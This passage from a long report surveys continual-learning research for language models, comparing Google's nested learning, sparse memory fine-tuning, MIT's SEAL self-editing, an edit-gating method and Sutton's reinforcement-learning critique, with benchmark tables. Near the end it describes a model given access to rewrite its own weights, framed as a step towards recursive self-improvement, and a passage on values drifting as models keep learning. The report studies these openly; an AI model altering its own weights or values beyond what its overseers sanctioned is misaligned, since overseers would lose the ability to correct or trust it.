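| Full attention | 18.53 | 17.92 | 52.25 | 53.38 |
| Titans | 15.60 | 15.60 | 56.82 | 56.82 |
| Hope | 15.11 | 14.39 | 57.23 | 58.04 |

Hope leads in both versions, but it beats Titans in accuracy by only 0.41 points in one and 1.22 in the other. Behrouz told The Cognitive Revolution that someone might fairly call such gains marginal. He uses these scores only to argue that Hope is no weaker than other designs at ordinary language tasks, since improving performance on them was never the aim.

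On long texts, the researchers used hidden-string tests like those that Tandon and colleagues gave TTT-E2E. These are the success rates, in percent, at 16,000 tokens:

| Design | Passkey | Number | Long random identifier | One of many similar entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| Hope-Attention | 100 | 94.4 | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
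| Hope | 100 | 78.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |

Hope does better than Titans but falls far behind full attention on the harder searches. Like TTT-E2E, it tends to lose arbitrary details when it compresses what it reads. Hope-Attention avoids this by keeping attention, and its scores are close to those of full attention except on the passkey test.

Hope did much better on BABILong, which asks questions about facts scattered through very long, mostly irrelevant text. After fine-tuning on the task, it still performed well at 10 million tokens, while the performance of Titans and another small model fell quickly after one million. Ten million tokens is more than a person hears and reads in six months, by Patel's estimate. But finding a few facts in that much text is much easier than learning a job from it. The researchers also note that small models, including Hope, can do far worse without the fine-tuning.

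For continual learning itself, they converted Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories in stages while still recognising the earlier ones. Two of the datasets consisted of customer requests, one with 150 kinds from many fields and the other with 77 kinds that all concern banking, and the third consisted of Wikipedia summaries on 70 topics. The researchers compared Hope with three alternatives:

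- **In-context learning:** the same Llama models, given the same extra training but with no change to their feed-forward blocks.
- **Elastic weight consolidation:** an older method that resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- **InCA:** a method that gives the model an external learner.

Hope was the most accurate on all three datasets.

Behrouz's favourite test gives a model learning material for Manchu and Kalamang, two languages it has hardly seen, and has it translate from them into English. A model relying on in-context learning could manage either language alone, but when it had to learn one after the other, it lost almost everything it had gained. Hope improved as the researchers added speeds, and with three extra ones it nearly matched the in-context model's results on each language alone. This is the paper's best evidence for its central idea, because the researchers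 varied the number of speeds directly.

### What they left out

None of the paper's main experiments shows that a model retains what it learned after the session ends. Behrouz and colleagues want models with no separate training and testing phases, and they class test-time training as a form of in-context learning because what the model learns disappears with the context. But their own models also learned Manchu and Kalamang in context, and the researchers did not test whether the models could still translate the languages later without the material.

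A larger gap, as Transformer points out, is that Google did not test whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings. The models that sorted banking requests into 77 categories were given the categories and examples, whereas an editor has to work out the categories from scattered reactions. The experiments also do not show whether the converted Llama models kept their other abilities, such as writing code, while they learned to sort requests.

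The researchers also left out some obvious competitors. Their category tests did not include the usual remedy of mixing in old data, and their tests of answering questions about long documents did not include Cartridges, a method that prepares a compact memory of a text in advance. They acknowledge that Cartridges has sometimes beaten in-context learning, but they argue that Hope uses more memory and that the two methods need such different amounts of computation that a fair comparison would require further work.

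### Google's confidence and Behrouz's doubt

In Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) presented the framework as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. They called it "a robust foundation" for closing the gap between today's forgetful models and the human brain. Their chart of long-text results showed Hope ahead of Titans and two other designs that compress what they read. The chart omitted full attention, which beats Hope on most of these tests in the full paper.

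Behrouz was more cautious when the investor asked him about continual learning, and doubted that his results were enough. In the full paper, which came out a month after the announcement, Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general". They regard forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more. This does not strictly contradict the announcement, which describes what the framework is for rather than what it has achieved. The paper is still the better guide, because in it the researchers concede a limitation of their own work.

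Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has also praised the work, and according to The Cognitive Revolution he sees it as a possible sign of a paradigm shift. Two researchers with no such tie to Google also assessed nested learning specifically: Bing Liu, the textbook author, and Chris Paxton, a roboticist who has worked on continual learning for home robots.

Liu thinks the method probably makes a model forget "a little bit less." That seems too harsh for the translation test, in which the ordinary model lost nearly everything and Hope recovered most of it. But he is right that the general problem remains, and the researchers agree. The translation result would count as promising by the standard set out earlier if the gain lasted beyond the session, but until someone shows that it does, it is safer to call the result incremental.

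### Four objections

Liu questioned the novelty of nested learning, telling Transformer that "the idea was already around". The paper does cite earlier work on its components. Researchers proposed networks with fast and slow weights in 1987, and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that modifies its own weights in 1993. Behrouz has replied that such complaints misunderstand the aim. He says the team included familiar concepts on purpose, to show that one framework covers them all and that it completes existing knowledge without contradicting it. Sensorimotor AI's *Nested Learning* (2026), the page for a talk he gave that February, praises the work as a "sweeping unification" for much the same reason. Behrouz's reply defends the theory, but Liu was talking about continual learning, and a unified description of old methods does not make any of them forget less. Liu's objection also matters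 less than it sounds, because an old idea that worked would refute Patel's fourth premise just as well as a new one.

**Scale.** In It Can Think's *Paper Notes*, Paxton wrote that Titans and Hope seem "fairly far from use on anything more than toy tasks" and would not replace GPT within a year. He still thought the underlying idea had "a ton of potential" and expected that current designs would eventually stop scaling. The results he showed were for language modelling and long texts, not for forgetting. Transformer compared Hope's 760 million to 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison leaves out the converted Llama models, which produced the main continual-learning results. The largest of these had 8 billion weights, about six times as many as the largest Hope but less than a hundredth of the Gemini estimate.

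Behrouz and colleagues say that Hope's advantage over other designs without attention grows with model size. In the full paper, its lead over Titans in accuracy rises from 0.60 points at the smaller size to 1.22 at the larger, but in the conference version it falls from 0.70 to 0.41. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend in any case.

Follow-up work from 2026 does little to weaken the objection. *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth as many as the larger original. It shows that outsiders can build the design, but not how the design behaves in a large model. According to its documentation, Google has released no official code or weights, so anyone checking the published scores has to train the model again. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) applies Hope's self-modifying memory to images, a new kind of data for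 the design, but leaves open how the design would perform at the size of a leading language model.

**Human-prepared data.** Liu objects that every current approach, including nested learning, still relies on people to prepare the model's data. This is true of the continual-learning experiments, which used labeled customer requests and prepared language material. The objection applies less to the update rule, which can learn by predicting the next token of any text. But as with test-time training, raw text does not indicate which parts are worth learning. Behrouz has not answered Liu directly. When Labenz asked how a user's reactions would reach such a model, Behrouz suggested starting with reinforcement learning from human feedback and then moving the results into slower parts of the model. He has also worked on a follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep*, in which a model generates its own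 practice text while idle and uses it for consolidation, the transfer of recent lessons into more lasting weights. Liu's standard for a human-level learner is higher. He thinks it would have to gather its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing.

Liu also warned that a model with several learning systems running at once can become "really hard to control", because when something goes wrong, nobody knows which system made the mistake. He added that such models need careful arrangements for which part to update and when. In Hope, people set the update timetable in advance, and performance changes with the number of speeds and with how often the slowest block updates. People can tell from a fixed timetable when each block changed, but not which block learned the wrong thing.

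The self-modifying memory is harder to manage because what it stores and how it learns change together. *VisionHOPE* offers some independent support for Liu here. It found that the memory's updates hit a "stability barrier" on images unless their step size was limited. This fix suggests that engineers can deal with this kind of instability, at least in vision models, but a numerically stable model can still learn something its owner would not want.

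Labenz raised that worry with Behrouz, asking how anyone could stop a model's values from drifting while it keeps learning. Behrouz said he had no concrete solution and called continual learning both an opportunity and a huge threat for privacy and alignment. He tentatively suggested storing the values people want in the more persistent parts of the model, so that later learning would be less likely to displace them. The slow blocks would then have to preserve a model's values as well as its skills, but the paper's main experiments test them only on skills and knowledge.

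## Memory layers and self-editing: choosing what to write into the weights

Nested learning protects old knowledge by limiting how often each part of a model changes. Memory layers limit which parts of the model can store new information, and self-editing has the model rewrite that information before training on it. Memory layers and self-editing both aim at changes that outlast the session, so they come closer than test-time training to what Patel's video editor needs.

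### Looking up a few entries in a large table

A standard feed-forward block uses all its weights on every token, so new lessons can disturb old ones. A memory layer replaces the block with a large table. Each entry has a key, which works like an address, and a value, which holds the content. Both are ordinary weights that training can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe what the layer does with each token:

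1. It turns the model's current representation of the token into a query, which is a list of numbers.
2. It compares the query with the keys and picks the 32 entries that match best.
3. It averages the values of those entries, counting the better matches more heavily.
4. It scales the result to suit the input and passes it to the next layer.

The researchers, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, put one memory layer in the middle of a model with 1.3 billion weights. The layer's table had a million entries, and the layer ran four lookups in it for each token. By their count, the layer used 32,768 weights at a time, compared with 50 million for the block it replaced.

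### Choosing which entries to change

Because each input uses so few of the table's entries, an update could change only those. Lin and colleagues found that this simple version still causes catastrophic forgetting. Some of the entries that a sentence uses also serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar, and changing them damages everything else that relies on them.

Their solution, sparse memory fine-tuning, borrows a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. It gives a high score to entries that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely:

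*score = share of this batch's lookups that went to the entry × log( ÷ (background batches that used the entry + 1))*

A batch is the group of texts used for one gradient step. The background batches are 1,000 random samples of ordinary training text. The developer can record once which entries these batches use and store the result with the model. Suppose a shop trains its support model on a statement about refunds, and the training causes 8,000 lookups. The table compares two entries, using natural logarithms.

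| Entry | Lookups, out of 8,000 | Background batches that used it, out of 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly grammar | 40 | 900 | 0.0005 |
| B, mostly refunds | 10 | 4 | 0.0066 |

Entry B scores about 13 times as high as entry A, although the refund statement used entry B a quarter as often as entry A. The software then changes the values of the highest-scoring entries and freezes everything else, including the keys. Lin and colleagues changed 500 entries per step when teaching single facts and 10,000 when teaching from documents.

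The background comparison matters most when few entries may change. When the researchers ranked entries by number of lookups alone and changed enough of them, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Fully fine-tuning the model with the table led to much worse forgetting, so a memory layer offers little protection unless researchers carefully choose what to update.

### How much the model forgot

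In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They turned each question into a statement, for example that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, and filled a training batch with paraphrases of that statement. The model saw the facts one after another, much as it might if users kept telling it things. They then measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions.

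| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as full fine-tuning and LoRA. It also forgot less in a second experiment, in which the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Those two methods learned as much as the sparse method in that experiment because the researchers had generated several varied rewrites of each passage.

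The percentages in the table are relative falls from a low starting point, because a model this small knows little of what NaturalQuestions tests. When the researchers trained an ordinary model so gently that it apparently learned nothing, it scored 0.14 on that benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The methods also used different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues chose whichever worked best for each method. They used plain gradient steps for their own method and AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, for the other two. In their appendix, LoRA trained with plain steps ended at 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, a loss of about a third instead of 71%. But it reached only 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Full fine-tuning with plain steps reached 0.65 and lost nearly all of its NaturalQuestions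 score. The researchers add that their method also forgot less when every method used AdamW. Its advantage therefore looks real, but the gap between 71% and 11% is partly due to their choice of an optimiser that made LoRA learn more of the new facts.

They also looked at which memory entries stored each fact. The paraphrases of a typical fact and its test question shared 100 to 500 entries, but changing far fewer was often enough. For the *Rising Damp* cat, they shared 169 entries, and changing 25 was enough. The chosen entries tended to correspond to names and other meaningful units, which suggests that the scoring formula finds roughly the right entries.

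Lin and colleagues call the method "a promising path" but acknowledge that they tested only factual learning, for which they accept that looking things up in stored documents is the natural solution today. They want an agent that gets better at programming as it gains experience, where it is much harder to know which old episode to look up. They name harder tasks and larger models as the next step. They also did not compare their method with the usual remedy of mixing in old data, which they consider effective but hard to sustain as a model's experience grows. By the grades set out earlier, the result is incremental, because a frozen model with good notes could also have supplied the same facts.

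### Adding a memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues trained their model with its memory layer from the start, which would be expensive for a company that already has a model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tried adding the layers to an already trained model. They took a Qwen model with half a billion weights and replaced three of its feed-forward blocks with empty memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations until it recovered before teaching it new facts.

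The model learned quickly with sparse updates, while with full fine-tuning it learned little in the same time and became worse at school-level mathematics. The researchers also tried replacing the scoring formula with one that favours entries whose use is surprising compared with ordinary text. The new formula reduced drift on one set of questions but caused slightly more forgetting on another, so they found no rule that was best everywhere.

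*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off on the same small model. Sparse updates improved its accuracy on medical exam questions by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of forgetting within about one point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot more but also learned more, whereas in Lin and colleagues' experiment the sparse method learned no less than they did. One possible reason is that exam questions demand more than single facts. Researchers in reinforcement learning have been the most insistent in asking whether changing so few weights can ever teach a broad skill.

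### A model that writes its own study material

Sparse memory fine-tuning starts from text that somebody has already put into a useful form. In self-editing, the model does this work itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL, and they compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The notes are the "self-edit", and the researchers at MIT used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write good ones:

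1. The model reads a passage and writes five alternative self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each edit, using a LoRA adapter.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the edit's score. The researchers repeated this three times per edit and averaged the results.
4. The software keeps the best edit for each passage and fine-tunes the original model to write more edits like it.

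The copies are only for scoring. The loop trains the original model to write better edits, a skill it can apply to passages it has not seen. The researchers ran two rounds of 50 passages each. They had also tried two reinforcement-learning algorithms that are more common, but found the training unstable.

They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly with the passage removed. In the first column, the model learned one passage at a time, and in the second, it learned 200 together.

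| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a model can get better at predicting a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. Rewriting the passage helped much more, even before the model had practised rewriting. Practice added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 for 200 passages.

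MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* credits the method with enabling a small model to outperform much larger ones. That claim needs qualifying for these questions, because GPT-4.1 did not answer them but wrote study material for the small model. The small model's own material worked slightly better than GPT-4.1's for single passages and clearly better for 200 passages.

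A comparison of prompts in the appendix also makes the reinforcement learning look less important. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, it reached 49.4% on single passages. Asking it for a long list of implications gave 49.3%. Both beat the 47.0% that SEAL reached with its standard prompt. Reinforcement learning raised the score with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%, but added only two to three points with the long-list prompt. Much of what the model learned from the first loop may therefore have been to write more.

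### Choosing settings for puzzles

SEAL's second experiment used the ARC puzzles and borrowed the method of Akyürek and colleagues, who had designed one recipe for test-time training by hand. Here a self-edit is a list of settings rather than text to study. The settings specify which flips and resizings to apply to the examples, how large the training steps should be, and how many passes to make over the data.

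| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0% |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20% |
| SEAL | 72.5% |
| The best recipe designed by people | 100% |

The jump from 20% to 72.5% comes from a small test. The one-billion-weight model practised on 11 puzzles and then made five attempts at each of eight new ones, and SEAL succeeded in 29 of those 40 attempts. The researchers had chosen only puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, which explains the perfect score in the last row. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose sensible training settings, though using one good recipe every time still worked better.

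### The cost of an edit and the damage it does

Zweiger and colleagues report that testing one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds, because each test involves fine-tuning a model and then checking its answers to questions. Most reinforcement learning on language models needs only a quick check of an answer. One round on 50 passages required 750 tests and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

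The loop also needs questions to score the edits. Every passage in the experiment came with some, but a podcast owner's complaint about a rough cut would not. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the original text is still in its context, but they did not try this.

The SEAL researchers tested what happens when edits accumulate. The model learned eight passages in sequence, with a new edit for each, and the researchers retested it on the earlier passages after every update. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined. The model did not collapse, and SEAL's training had not rewarded it for remembering. But eight passages is very few, and a self-editing model in regular use would take in more than that within hours.

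The researchers' own verdict on SEAL matches this evidence. They call it "a promising step" in their paper, and in November 2025 Zweiger told MIT News that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off". He hoped such models could eventually help with scientific research. By the grades used here, the SQuAD result is incremental because the model could already understand these passages when they were in its context.

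### One refund policy, learned two ways

Suppose the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and wants its support model to know. The two methods would handle the change differently:

| | Sparse memory fine-tuning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to store | People supply the new rule and paraphrases of it | People supply the new rule, and the model decides which consequences to write out |
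| Where it goes | A few hundred entries that the rule uses much more than ordinary text does | A LoRA adapter that affects many layers |
| What the update may overwrite | The values of those entries | Anything the adapter affects |

A model using SEAL might write that a customer who bought a coat 20 days ago can no longer return it. Training on that sentence should help the model use the rule, because it is closer to what customers ask than the rule itself. Sparse memory fine-tuning doesn't generate such sentences, but it does more to protect what the model has already learned about shipping and warranties. Because the methods solve different parts of the problem, a developer could combine them by having the model write the study material and then storing the result in a memory layer. Lin and colleagues partly did this in their experiment with Wikipedia passages, which used rewrites generated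 by a separate method.

Neither method may make the model forget the 30-day refund rule, as the shop wants. If the old rule sits in the entries that the new one uses, an update may replace it, but if part of it sits in the frozen weights, the model could end up with both rules. The main experiments on both methods measured whether models learned new facts and kept old ones, not whether they could replace one fact with another. Song and colleagues did test corrections, using a simpler kind of update, and their models failed.

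The shop could also write "14 days" in a note and change it again next year. Neither method includes a step for deciding whether a fact belongs in the weights at all.

### The case for training on a team's knowledge

Jessy Lin has since co-founded Engram with Dan Biderman to put this kind of knowledge into weights commercially. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Biderman said that nobody has yet worked out what a model should internalise and what it should look up. As examples, he said that a person should leave a hotel room number from a year ago on paper, but that the password to one's home is worth remembering for years. He also said that many facts change all the time and are challenging to put into weights, which is probably true of the refund period.

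The founders' argument is strongest for knowledge that no single document contains. Engram trains a separate model for each team on its documents and its conversations with AI agents. The model should then know the team's projects and how the team works, as a long-time employee would. Lin argued that a model that only searches cannot notice that two colleagues' projects are related unless someone asks it to look. VentureBeat's report on SEAL makes a similar case with a coding assistant that needs to internalise a company's software framework.

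They also argue that it would save money. Biderman said that a trained model could use a hundredth as many tokens, because it would not have to reread the same files for every question. In some cases, he said, it could answer in 100 tokens when the best frontier models would use 100,000. Training also uses computation, so the saving depends on how often people ask questions and how quickly the knowledge goes out of date.

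Engram names Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners. Its founders profit if customers believe that notes are not enough, so their estimates need outside confirmation. Their technical claims are more modest than their pitch. Engram uses many kinds of adapters, including LoRA and sparse designs, and does not rely on memory layers alone. Biderman called it "pretty hard" to train on a customer's data without destroying the model. Lin said everyone was still waiting for the first proof of concept of an AI intern that people can teach over time and that actually improves.

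### Refusing harmful edits

One response to SEAL's forgetting is to test each edit before making it permanent. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much a new edit damages what the model learned from earlier ones. The gate accepts the edit if the damage is within a set limit. Otherwise, it scales the edit down just enough to meet the limit, or rejects it if even a very weak version does too much harm.

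The researchers, at the University of Miami, tried three gates, each with a different measure of the damage. The first counted how many earlier questions the model now got wrong and allowed a drop of 7%. The second measured how much confidence the model had lost in its answers, and the third measured how far its word predictions had moved from the original model's. Across 12 runs of eight edits each, the first gate allowed the largest total improvement, about 40%. The models drifted by similar amounts under all three gates, so the size of a change was a poor guide to whether it was useful.

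The main results compare the three gates and use the better of two evaluations for each, so they are weak evidence of how much forgetting a gate prevents compared with SEAL alone. The gate also protects only what its questions cover. If it tests the shop's model only on shipping and warranties after the refund edit, it won't detect that the model has become worse at writing polite emails. Hoy and Celik acknowledge that the checks take extra computation, that a strict gate can block useful edits, and that they tested only factual questions.

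### Changing weights without training

A year later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming session. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the effects, but the software blocked gradients and optimisers. Before submitting a change, the model saw its results on a reserved set of practice problems and could withdraw the change.

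In the best of the first eight sessions, accuracy on 490 problems the model had not seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. In another session, it reached 61.3%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight. The sessions with the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor, and the finished edit requires no extra computation for later answers.

The successful edits made a fairly specific fault less common. The original model sometimes got stuck and ran out of tokens, in one case after repeating the same sentence 549 times. This is a lasting improvement in how the model works, and the model found it by studying its own failures, so it comes closer to "promising" than anything else in this section. But the edits taught the model nothing new about the world or an employer. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show whether edits can build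 on one another.

The ability depended heavily on size. A model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had broken it. One with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale and call it a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement. Their evidence is one family of models at four sizes, of which only the largest succeeded. If the trend holds, though, results from small models could underestimate what much larger ones can do with access to their own weights.

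### Who has judged the two proposals

Most of the outside judgments of these proposals come from researchers who built on them. Goyal and colleagues call sparse memory fine-tuning promising but object that it relied on "rigid heuristics" to choose entries and on custom models that others could not easily use. Hoy and Celik call SEAL "powerful" but consider its lack of a gate a key limitation. Both groups were proposing a fix for the fault they described, so they had a reason to stress it. But the faults are real, and SEAL's designers had themselves reported that the model forgets.

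The best-known participants in the timelines debate have said much less. Transformer's survey of the debate quotes Amodei and Douglas on continual learning in general, and reports that Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that its absence is a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it. None of them mentions memory layers or SEAL in these remarks, so we can't tell whether Karpathy would count either paper among those still needed. Liu was also speaking about the field as a whole and named neither paper, but his complaint that current approaches all depend on human-prepared data applies to both, because people supplied the facts for one and the test questions for the other.

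## The reinforcement-learning tradition: why partial updates may not be enough

Sparse memory fine-tuning teaches a model a fact by changing a few hundred table entries and freezing everything else. Some researchers in reinforcement learning doubt that such small changes can add up to real learning. The best known of them is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found the field. He made his case to Patel in September 2025 and again in 2026, with his former student Khurram Javed, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Both interviews are about learning in general, so applying them to the four proposals is an inference.

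### Learning from experience

Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd. He told Sequoia Capital that nobody needed it before the AI boom because all learning was continual. Unlike animals, language models finish a training phase and then stop, so in his view a released model does not learn at all. Javed made the same point more carefully, acknowledging that new text in the context window changes the model's state, though not its weights.

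Sutton also objects to what the models learn from. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, his interview with Patel, he described an agent that acts, senses the result and receives a reward, repeatedly throughout its life. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that experience, so it can check them against what happens next. A language model learns from examples of what people said. Sutton argued that it has no goal, and that without one there is no right thing for it to say. Patel replied that the model predicts the next token and learns from its prediction errors. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, whereas he meant predicting how the world will respond to that action.

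In video editing, a model trained on finished episodes learns which cuts editors tend to make. Sutton's kind of agent would make a cut, expect the owner to like it, and change its behavior if he complained.

Patel pointed out that models trained with reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which looks like pursuing a goal. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, closer to planning with known rules than to discovering how the world works. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued more broadly that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery. That claim has held up badly in mathematics, where models have solved famous open problems. It remains more plausible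 for the editor, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for whether a pause is funny.

### Would changing a few weights be enough?

Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked Sutton whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, or whether all of them had to change. He didn't give a number, but told her to think of all the new concepts that formed while a language model was being created, and said that this process has to continue: "You don't want that to happen just once."

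This requirement concerns what the updates can produce. Sutton can hardly object to small updates as such, since his own remedy would barely change most weights on any one example. His answer counts against designs in which most of the network can never change, because the frozen part can't form new concepts. An editing model might know what jokes and pauses are but have no concept for the particular way this host teases his guests. It could then store fifty of the owner's corrections without detecting what they have in common.

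By this standard, test-time training as Tandon and colleagues use it falls short in two ways. First, only the last quarter of their network can change, so the earlier layers keep representing the input in the same way, and the reset discards whatever the later layers learn. Second, the learning signal is mostly wrong for Sutton's purposes, because most of the text a model processes is not a response to anything it did. The owner's reply to a rough cut is an exception. Training on such replies would come closer to learning from experience, though the model would still lack a goal.

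Nested learning is the closest of the four proposals to Sutton's ideas, since both rely on parts that learn at different speeds. But Hope updates whole blocks on a schedule its designers set, whereas Sutton wants the system to learn how fast each weight should change. Hope's self-modifying memory comes closer to this by adjusting some of its own update rules.

Memory layers probably do worst by this tradition's standards. Sparse memory fine-tuning can change what an entry contains but not which inputs retrieve it, so it is better suited to learning a new fact, such as a changed refund period, than a new concept. SEAL's adapters reach many layers and could in principle change more of the model. But people chose the passages and wrote the questions that scored the edits, so the model did not discover through its own actions what it needed to learn.

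### A step size for every weight

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Part of his solution is step-size optimisation, in which the system learns a separate step size for each weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so new learning would change only the relevant weights.

An example with two weights shows the effect. Suppose an editing model predicts how many seconds of a pause to keep by adding two weights. Weight A applies to every video and starts at 2, while weight B applies only to comedy and starts at 0. Interviews need two-second pauses, which the model already predicts correctly. For a comedy special that needs three-second pauses, it also predicts 2, so the squared error is 1 and the gradient for each weight is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. The table compares one update with equal step sizes and one with separate step sizes.

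| | Equal step sizes | Separate step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Step size for A | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Step size for B | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| A after the update | 2.5 | 2.02 |
| B after the update | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Pause in comedy (should be 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Pause in interviews (should be 2) | 2.5 | 2.02 |

Both updates teach the comedy lesson completely, but the one with equal step sizes also spoils the interviews.

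A real system would not be told which weight is which, but it can find out because each new example tests the updates made so far. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's talk at NeurIPS in 2025, calls this process "online cross-validation". With equal step sizes, the next interview would push A back down and the next comedy special would push it up again, while B would only ever go up. A weight's step size is probably too large if its corrections keep reversing and too small if they keep agreeing, so the system should shrink A's step size and enlarge B's.

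This example is an easy case for the method because A and B divide the work neatly. In a large network, thousands of weights may each contribute a little to both interviews and comedy. Another limitation is that learned step sizes protect existing concepts but don't create new ones.

### Fresh units for a network that stops learning

Sutton would generate new concepts through continual backpropagation. He considers gradients, which standard backpropagation calculates, too slow on their own because they move a weight only in directions already known to help. He would therefore keep adding random new units, the neuron-like elements that weights connect, and use training to determine which are useful.

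The evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. The paper showed that a network that trains for long enough can lose its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn anything new. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because a network that has lost its plasticity might still remember everything it learned earlier.

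In their main experiment, they gave a network a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about the same as or worse than a linear network, a much simpler model that only adds up weighted inputs.

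They saw the same pattern in two other settings:

- **More and more categories.** A network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.
- **A walking robot.** A simulated robot shaped like an ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, it failed every time, although nothing about the floor or the task had changed.

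Inside the networks, many units had gone dormant or become near copies of one another. Continual backpropagation replaces such units as it goes:

1. The network takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. The software updates a running score of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Every so often, it removes the unit with the lowest score, sparing units too new to judge.
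4. It puts a new unit in the same place, with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. If its output were only 0.01, it would contribute 0.006 and be a likely candidate for removal. The zeros in the last step keep a new unit from disturbing the network before training has made it useful. The researchers replaced units rarely, about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

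Continual backpropagation did best on the photograph tasks and eliminated the loss of learning ability in the 100-category test. Combined with L2 regularisation, a common technique that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero, it also kept the robot improving throughout the experiment. Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component that gradients cannot supply. That conclusion looks too strong given their own results, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet the network using it alone kept improving over at least 5,000 photograph tasks. L2 alone worked less well on the robot, because the weights became too small for it to settle on a good way of walking.

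"Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" did not test a language model, because even one training run would have cost millions of dollars. It also deliberately excluded forgetting by keeping the old categories in the training data. The paper is therefore good evidence that some networks stop learning and that fresh units help, but it does not support Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable. That claim depends on the learned step sizes.

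### Why they would train a new model

Huang asked whether these methods could work for large language models. Javed said "absolutely", but he did not think anyone could simply start updating an existing model this way. A model has to learn how to keep learning while it learns the knowledge itself, and today's models have learned only the knowledge. So he would train a new foundation model from scratch.

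In a toy experiment by Tandon and colleagues, updates worked far better in a model prepared for them, which supports Javed's view. But Feng and colleagues added their updates to an existing model. Their aim was much more modest than Javed's, but their result suggests that developers may not always have to start again.

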